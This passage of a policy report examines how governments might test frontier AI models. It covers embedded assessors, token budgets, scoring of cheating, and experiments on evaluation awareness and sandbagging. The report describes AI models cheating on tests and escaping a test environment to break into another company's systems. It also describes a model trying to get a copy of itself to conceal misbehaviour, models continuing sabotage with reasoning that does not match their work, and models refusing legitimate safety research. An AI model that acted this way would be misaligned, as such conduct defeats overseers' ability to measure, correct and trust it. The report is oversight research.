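A legislature could require nearly everything in the table by statute, because each entry is an object, a permission or a number of days. It could not make an engineer volunteer useful advice, and it could only partly secure what is in the information column. A law can require a description of the company's test methods, but only someone who wants the tester to understand them will write a really useful one.

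### Testers inside the company

Some risks depend on systems that developers use only internally. Companies that use AI agents in their own research rely on internal monitors to catch misbehaving agents, and someone querying the model from outside can't tell whether those monitors work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting independent assessors in the company's offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work.

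Developers have given outside researchers internal access on a small scale. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitors and also found new weaknesses.

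Both exercises on monitors used only one or two people and still found faults, which suggests that the companies' own checks had missed a good deal. Neither company had a second team try the same thing remotely, so it is hard to tell how much being on site helped the testers. Even on site, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

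The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and receive whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not findings merely for being unfavourable.

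A statute could require most of this, including a desk, an account on the company's systems, the right to interview staff and the right to arrive unannounced. It would be harder to guarantee what assessors learn informally. All the trials so far were by invitation, and staff who saw the assessor as an inspector might have their frank conversations elsewhere. Still, an unwelcome assessor with an employee's access could examine monitoring logs that no remote tester would see, so this kind of access may remain more useful than most when a company is reluctant.

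### Computing budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, each about the length of a short word. Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task. In hacking tests the cap used to matter little, because a model that got stuck early generally stayed stuck. AISI and Irregular, a security company, then tested older and newer models with much higher caps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

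AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up that summer, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

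If a law treated any model with a time horizon above 8 hours as dangerous and fixed the test budget at 2.5 million tokens, a frontier model would pass easily, but a criminal who paid for more tokens could use it for 14-hour tasks. This would happen even if the developer hid nothing and the tester followed the law.

The error is this large because a fixed token budget runs out on the hardest tasks first. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. According to The Decoder, horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower budget and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one.

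The 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in the AI Security Institute's suite took 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The tasks had become too easy for those two models, so no token budget would have shown how much more they could do. A statute that fixed the test tasks would eventually have the same problem.

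AISI staff have also checked whether compute budgets affect results outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five public tests, using the same software throughout. They compared success rates at the largest budget that published tests typically use and at a bigger one.

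| Test | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
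| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath calls for some caution because the team used only 12 of its problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual token budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, the models had stopped improving long before they ran out of tokens.

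In half of the attempts, the team told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone using a model to answer a hard chemistry question usually has no such feedback, whereas a hacker can normally tell whether an attack has worked, so the large gains in cyber tests are probably more realistic. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models compared were still improving at 50 million tokens.

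No single token limit would suit every test. When METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on software tasks, going beyond 5 million helped only modestly. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", which a tester finds by raising the limit until the model stops solving new tasks. AISI has also released a tool that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they have settled. A statute could require testers to set their own limit using a rule like this.

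The extra tokens need not cost much. At the 50-million cap, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at the average price, which is little money for a government, though longer simulated attacks cost more. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR tokens as well as access. If a law required only access, the government would have to pay for the tokens, and if developers had to hand over the weights, it would need to find hardware to run them.

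### Deciding what counts as a success

AI models sometimes get the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected cheating more often than it had with any public model tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR therefore had to choose how to score those attempts. Counting them as failures, as it normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours at a 50% success rate. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

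Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success rather than failure made much less difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as success. The ratio between the two scores rose from about 1.4 to more than 20 over those seven months, and neither ratio depends on a developer having prepared its model for METR. AISI has the same difficulty, and in July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

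A law that attached a consequence to a single score would have to pick one of METR's three numbers. It would also have to give testers a record of what the model did, since someone who saw only the final answers might accept the 270-hour figure as accurate. METR had the model's unedited reasoning, but it also relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

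### Taking the developer's word

METR has relied on information from OpenAI since at least its test of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR concluded that GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research or by spreading and surviving on their own. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. The public report left out the checklist's exact wording, but METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

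METR was more open about the equivalent statements when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It published a summary of them, said it had not verified them, and assumed in its assessment that they were true. The last column below shows how a tester might have checked each one.

| What METR needed to believe | What OpenAI told it | What could check this |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not made the test misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training records, or extra training by the tester |
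| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Full internal test reports and interviews with staff |
| The model could not easily tamper with the evidence | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and people had some oversight of its security-critical work | Inspection inside the company |

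If the statement in the first row had been false, METR could have learned little from the time horizon about what the model could do. METR itself looked for signs of deliberate underperformance by reading samples of the model's reasoning. It found none, but described its evidence as weak.

OpenAI gave METR more for GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version, a version without safeguards, updated answers to a questionnaire, and reports of incidents inside the company. Some incidents were unflattering, including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents. It added that if future models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional test before release could not show whether they had.

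As a condition of this openness, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could remove the developer's veto, at least over what the tester tells the government.

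A law that punished false assurances would probably make the assurances more reliable where they state facts about what the company did. Whether OpenAI trained a model to do badly at certain tasks has a definite answer, and records exist that could prove it. If a false statement carried a penalty, someone senior would have a reason to find out the answer before signing.

Statements of opinion are different. OpenAI also told METR that there was no particular reason to expect the model's reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume. That is helpful coming from people who know the model, but a cautious lawyer would delete it from a sworn answer or qualify it until it meant little. The lawyer would also scrutinize the word "drastically" in the promise about techniques, since a company might reasonably decide that a technique that improved scores by a third was not drastic.

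Delayed answers could do as much harm as evasive ones. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it got answers to more than two dozen questions about specific passages. If a legal department had to review each answer, an exchange of that length could take up most of a three-week testing period.

A sensible law might require developers to sign a short list of factual statements and leave the rest to conversations that officials could not use to punish honest mistakes. On balance, this would probably strengthen developers' assurances, because the most important one, about suppressed abilities, is factual. But nobody has compared developers' answers with and without a legal duty, and a badly drafted duty could easily lead them to submit long, cautious documents and stop talking informally with officials.

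### Picking the best of many versions

The clearest evidence that developers prepare for known tests comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

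Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody changes a model. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Developers can also train for the ranking. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a large effect for a change in training data alone. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than competitors' models. This gave them a motive to find fault, but the result of their training experiment doesn't depend on whether the site treated developers fairly.

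With Llama 4 Maverick, Meta went further than choosing among similar versions. It tuned an experimental version for conversation, which did very well on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, and released a different version to the public. Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the two versions would match.

Some companies will submit many versions of a model when the rules permit it and the result matters to them. This is relevant to government testing, but none of the evidence here proves that any developer has gamed a government test. Developers want a high place in a public ranking because it sells products, but they would want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, whose results are often confidential. Chatbot Arena's organisers had also allowed the private testing, whereas deceiving AISI would put at risk a relationship that companies have found useful.

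A government test that permitted this would lose a lot of information. Take the invented test from the start of this report, which misses 10% of dangerous models, and let each developer submit five equally dangerous versions and release any that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The test's effective sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 59%. Nearly every harmless model now passes as well, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 2.7% to about 9%. In practice, versions of the same model would tend to fail in similar ways, so the loss of sensitivity would be smaller.

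The remedy is to count every version a developer tests. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish all scores permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A government could keep the scores confidential and still require developers to register each version they submit. This requirement would be hard to enforce on a company that could take its models elsewhere, so compulsory access has an advantage here.

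### Safety repairs and leaked questions

When a developer strengthens its filters after a tester breaks them, the tester can confirm the improvement by attacking again with methods the developer hasn't seen. Both the earlier and later results are worth keeping, because the earlier ones show what the developer missed without help.

Narrow fixes are harder to spot. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests on a list its developer knows, but only 60% of new requests on the same subjects. A tester who used only the known list would report excellent safeguards. With both sets, the tester would see the 35-point gap and know that much of the improvement was limited to the listed requests. Known requests are therefore still useful, provided the tester also has private ones for comparison.

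Test questions do not stay private for long when the model runs on the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena because their models took part in so many contests. A government tester that sends private questions to a company's servers takes the same risk, and has to rely on a promise not to keep them or a rule against keeping them, like the European Commission's. If a law gave the tester the model's weights, the tester could run the model on its own machines without sending the questions to the company.

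Test questions can also leak by accident, when a public test ends up in web pages that a developer collects for training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section of about four pages on decontamination, which means keeping test material out of training data. Private questions reduce this risk, but they don't stop a model from finding the answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Preventing that takes more secure test software and someone to read the transcripts.

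Keeping test questions secret also means that fewer people can find mistakes in them. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A developer whose launch depended on such a test would understandably demand to see the questions its model had failed, and an appeal could expose them to the company's engineers. A compulsory scheme would need a steady supply of new questions to replace those exposed. AISI has less need to show its questions to anyone because its results carry no penalty.

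### Matching the tested model to the released one

Testers may examine a different model from the one the public gets, even when nobody intends to mislead them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during 20 business days of testing. Differences between versions can affect results. For example, AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

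A tester with the weights can check for changes by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if even one number in the model does. This takes little computation, but it would flag a harmless late correction as readily as the substitution of a different model, so a law would also need to specify which changes require a new test. Someone who can only query the model has to send the same prompts to the earlier and later versions and compare the answers. That would probably catch a difference as broad as a change in conversational style, but it could miss one confined to a few dangerous tasks.

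Testing only the final version would avoid the mismatch, but that version may exist for just a few days before launch. Testers could instead spend several weeks on an earlier version and then repeat their most revealing tests on the final one. Repeating those tests would be essential if a developer kept training its model during the 21 days that S. 5061 allows.

Repeating tests after release would also catch later changes, since developers update models already on sale. A tester can do some of this with an ordinary account, but the public version has its filters on, so it cannot be used to confirm an earlier result from a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those versions' written reasoning, for monitoring after release. A company has less to gain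 from a tester's help after launch than just before it, so a continuing legal duty may add most to voluntary access at this stage.

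## Experiments on models that recognise tests or underperform

A tester can have the right version of a model, a large token budget and honest answers from the developer, and still get a misleading result because the model behaves differently during tests. For this to happen, the model must distinguish a test from ordinary use, act on that distinction and escape detection. Experiments suggest that today's models recognise most tests when asked to. The effect of recognising a test on behaviour varies between models, and testers have been bad at detecting deliberate underperformance unless they could train the model themselves.

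### How well models can tell

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They asked nine frontier models which of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents working with software tools, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

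Li and colleagues, who include two AISI researchers, ran a similar exercise with newer models and material. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

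These scores depend partly on which questions researchers ask. Needham's team chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately, scores rose by up to 0.08. They also found that every model judged transcripts written by Claude to look more like real use than those written by other companies' models. Someone comparing two developers' models could mistake either effect for a real difference in awareness.

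Models also misclassify real use as tests. In one part of the study, six models did so in about half of their answers about real coding sessions. If a model behaves differently when it classifies a session as a test, this error will cause the same change in ordinary use, so the test result may be more representative than the recognition score suggests.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, an assumption they did not test.

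### What models write and what their internal signals suggest

Developers usually use a narrower measure: how often a model mentions a possible test without being asked. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, November 2026), OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

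These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which company's models recognise tests more often. They also leave out any recognition that a model doesn't write down. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at the model's internal signals as well as its words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests.

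A transcript can contain many turns, and the share of individual turns was much lower. hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, gives Anthropic's breakdown:

| Sign of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs that the model suspected a test appeared in 6.8% of turns, but the model also wrote about the possibility in only 0.3% of turns. A tester who read every word would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. Internal signals are hard to interpret, and some of those turns may be false alarms, but the gap is too wide to treat a model's silence as proof that it suspects nothing.

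Anthropic thought the overall rate was low enough that, with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme cases. The Institute for Security and Technology was less reassured, because awareness rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those where a model might resist a shutdown. The institute's argument is stronger, because an average over many routine scenarios is a poor guide to the few whose results a government most wants to trust.

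Since 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh that absence against the evidence of evaluation awareness.

### Clues in the tester's own systems

Much of this research concerns the wording of a task, but a model with software tools can also examine the computer it is running on. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how an open-source agent, OpenClaw, identified the institute in April 2026. Staff had told the agent to find out how and why they had deployed it, and had cut off outside network access except for the connections it needed to run.

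The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and an employee's name in a username. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models AISI had trained for its experiments, and the agent used them to work out what the institute had been studying and when. After each round the staff removed clues, but the agent repeatedly found the same information elsewhere. It concluded that it was in a test environment.

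The experiment shows that a government tester is hard to disguise. Removing every clue may not help, because an agent can take an unusually empty computer as a sign of a test. AISI had asked the agent to investigate its surroundings, so the experiment does not show that models do this on their own initiative.

None of these clues was related to whether the developer had consented. If a law moved testing onto a government's own machines, as Senator Warner's S. 5061 would allow, the test environment might contain many signs that the agency was running the test. Tests on the developer's systems can look more like ordinary use, but they risk exposing the questions to the developer.

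### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. They have tried to do this mainly by editing the model's written reasoning and by altering its internal signals.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed passages in which a model reasoned that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions, meaning actions hidden from the user. Some of the improvement that developers had measured after training models not to scheme in this way may therefore have come from the models noticing the tests.

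Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran a similar experiment on open models that reason in writing, and found almost no effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the effect on the models' answers as small at most. The two results are compatible, because they concern different models and different behaviour. Deleting a model's written remark about being tested might also leave its recognition of the test in place.

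Internal signals avoid that difficulty. Hua and colleagues studied a model that tended to add type hints, optional labels in computer code, when it recognised a test. The labels were harmless, but they made it easy to see whether the model was acting as it would in a test. Li and colleagues note that Hua's team and others strengthened or weakened the signals linked to awareness and showed that this affected behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did the same for behaviour that matters to safety, and found that the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

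The direction of the error matters as much as its size, because a tester who knows only that a model was aware of the test cannot tell which way to correct the result. The usual concern is that a model will behave well because it knows it is being tested, so that the test understates the danger. A model that recognises a simulation may also behave badly because it expects no real consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger. This is one possible reading of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks.

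*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models from seven families and finds that a model's ability to detect a test, the change in its behaviour, and researchers' ability to control that change can diverge substantially. A regulator that capped scores on a recognition benchmark might therefore reject a model that recognises tests but behaves the same during them, and accept one that recognises tests less often but changes its behaviour whenever it does.

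*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on invented documents about how evaluations are designed then scored as safer on safety tests, without writing anything about a test. This should concern anyone drafting a public testing rule, because a statute, its guidance and years of published results would also describe how an evaluation works, and developers collect public documents for training. Nobody has shown that a real testing law would have this effect, and AISI's published methods could have it just as well. But a compulsory scheme usually has to publish more about its procedures, because the companies it binds are entitled to know what it requires.

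### AISI's search for sabotage

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make its tests more realistic so that models recognise them less often. It first described this work in November 2025, when it tested whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the details for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

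In each scenario, the tested model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second model played the user and simulated the computer. The task might be to produce training data that would make a future model less inclined to protect itself. The staff varied the purpose of the research, the method, the model's independence and whether the work might lead to the tested model's replacement, and then looked for deliberately poor work.

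The tests found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. The most common problem was refusal. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate, such as work on reducing a model's independence. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help AISI's staff with their own research. These two cases are only weak evidence that the test result recurs in real use, but such evidence is rare.

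The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be under test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI did not have access to GPT-5's reasoning, so this is almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 recognised the tests.

To check how realistic the simulation was, AISI took records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarised the jobs and reran them in the simulation. It then asked the Claude models to tell the simulated jobs from the real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

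Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the situation was so sensitive. More realism may not fix this, because a test of whether a model would undermine safety research has to give it a chance to do so, and few ordinary tasks offer one. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might reasonably suspect a test in a real situation of the same kind. If so, its suspicion would not make the test unrepresentative.

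In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* extended the work to 297 scenarios and four newer models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, no model started any sabotage, and the two newest almost never refused to help. All four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

How reassuring that is depends on how consistently a model recognises tests. Suppose a model would sabotage 10% of the jobs it believed were real and none that it believed were tests. If it recognised 80% of the 297 scenarios as tests, it would take about 59 for real work and sabotage about six, and the chance of AISI seeing no sabotage would be about 0.2%. If it recognised 99%, it would take only about three for real work, and the chance of AISI seeing no sabotage would be about 74%. A large and varied set of scenarios can therefore expose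 a model that is good at recognising tests, but will usually miss one that recognises nearly all of them. A model that also held back whenever it was unsure would be harder to catch than either.

AISI also tried a method that relies less on a model starting sabotage spontaneously. It gave each model a record of work in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible work 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

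These situations are artificial, and AISI does not know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. But a tester who could read only the finished work, and not the models' reasoning that Anthropic chose to give AISI, would have missed the most worrying difference between the models.

### A contest to find underperforming models

Sabotage concerns what a model chooses to do, while strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, hides what it can do. Testers are less likely to spot sandbagging by reading transcripts, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like a genuine one.

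*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which AISI measured how well testers could detect underperforming models. One team prepared five models. Two, named Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability on certain tests, but a hidden trigger restored that ability, which let the organisers prove it was there. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming.

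At first, the testers had 160 hours of working time in total. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look at internal signals, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the other two.

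They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Their estimate of the chance that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%. But their estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%, so they wrongly cleared a model they had previously identified as underperforming. They finished with two of the five models classified correctly. One of those was a harmless model that they gave a 49% chance of underperforming, just below the 50% limit for clearing it.

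AISI counts ten methods in the study. The testers used some during the contest, and both teams tried the rest together afterwards, when everyone knew the answers.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Queries | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Prompting for a better performance | Queries | Unreliable, though it helped raise suspicion of Oak |
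| Having the model write as the user | Queries | No promise when tried afterwards |
| Checking internal signals for deception | Internal activity | Pointed to one underperformer, with false alarms on harmless models |
| Checking internal signals for underperformance | Internal activity | Some promise afterwards |
| Disturbing internal signals to see whether scores rise | Internal activity | Some promise afterwards |
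| Breaking internal signals into simpler features | Internal activity | Some promise afterwards |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Extra training | Restored the full ability of both underperformers, but sometimes improved harmless models |
| Training on answers from other tests | Extra training | Ineffective |
| Training the model not to refuse | Extra training | Ineffective |

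The most successful method needed only one correct example. The testers ran out of time before using it on Oak's hacking test or on one of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have exposed Oak and probably cleared the harmless model.

The contest involved one team and five models, so it cannot give a general detection rate. It may also have made the testers' job harder than it is at present, because one team had directly trained models to underperform. That is closer to the case of a dishonest developer than to a model that decides for itself to underperform. The reasoning of a model that decides for itself might reveal the underperformance, but such a model might also resist the training that worked here.

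There is little sign so far that real models have deceived AISI in this way. AISI reported in a research update that it had searched its past tests for overt signs of underperformance and found some evaluation awareness and some half-hearted refusals, but no sandbagging. It also reported that its detection methods worked less well on a larger model and a harder task. The result is therefore only mildly reassuring, because the testers might have missed sandbagging that did occur.

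The difference between restoring a model's ability and proving that the model had been hiding it matters for a law. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and 70% after training on one correct answer. The 70% is enough for a government that wants to know what the model could do for an attacker, whatever the reason for the lower first score. But to fine the developer for cheating, the government has to rule out the innocent explanation that the example taught the model something. The contest suggests that testers are much closer to restoring ability than to proving it was hidden, so a penalty for hidden ability might rarely be enforceable on test results alone, and most of the evidence would have to come from training records and sworn answers.

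### Cheating in the other direction

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model can honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks. If it finds the answers to ten more and nobody notices, the tester records 60. If it instead deliberately fails 20 tasks it could have solved, the tester records 30. If it did both, it would score 40, and the tester could not tell from the total alone that anything was wrong.

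AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it. The tasks asked models to hack, but only within set limits. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were off limits, or probed the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, and AISI thinks much depends on how a developer trained its model.

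One likely cause, according to NIST, is that developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing tasks. A model can learn to get the reward through a loophole, and may then look for similar loopholes in a government's automatically graded tests.

The 14.1% for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs. If all 67 cheating attempts had gone unnoticed and succeeded where honest attempts would have failed, the model's score would have been about 14 points too high. Cheating can affect other measures far more, as in METR's estimates of 11 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says that its staff read transcripts for all of its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. Counting every cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there.

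AISI found most of this cheating with an automated monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples that people had identified to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. AISI describes the rates as minimum estimates. Asking the models was much less useful, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete, since they often cheated without discussing it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

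A model's actions may become more dependable evidence than its reasoning. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitors working only from the model's actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to follow. Access to reasoning is still valuable, as the Mythos Preview results show, but a law that guaranteed access only to reasoning could leave testers relying on evidence that is becoming less useful.

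If a high score could delay a launch, the developer will want to show that its model cheated, and will probably search the transcripts for proof. It has no such reason to point out that a low score is too low. Compulsory testing with serious consequences would therefore tend to correct inflated scores but not deflated ones, so testers should spend most of their own effort on deflated scores.

### Standard and repeated tests

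A test required by law might be easier for models to recognise than AISI's changing collection of scenarios. Fairness to companies seems to require giving every model the same test, and using it for years makes results comparable. Both practices would give developers and models more chances to become familiar with the test.

No published experiment appears to have compared how well models recognise a fixed official test with how well they recognise one that changes from release to release. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025). Anthropic used a set of scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. It chose not to publish the full results because Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested. The scenarios were many similar versions of three basic stories, and Anthropic expected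 that the model was still aware of being tested even when it did not say so.

This counts more against narrow tests than against repeated ones, because three unusual stories might have looked artificial to Haiku 4.5 the first time it saw them. The evidence does suggest that adding more versions of the same story helps little. In the invented example of the 297 scenarios, a model that recognised 80% of them almost certainly revealed itself, but only because its mistakes were spread across different scenarios. If all 297 had been versions of one story, it might have recognised every one.

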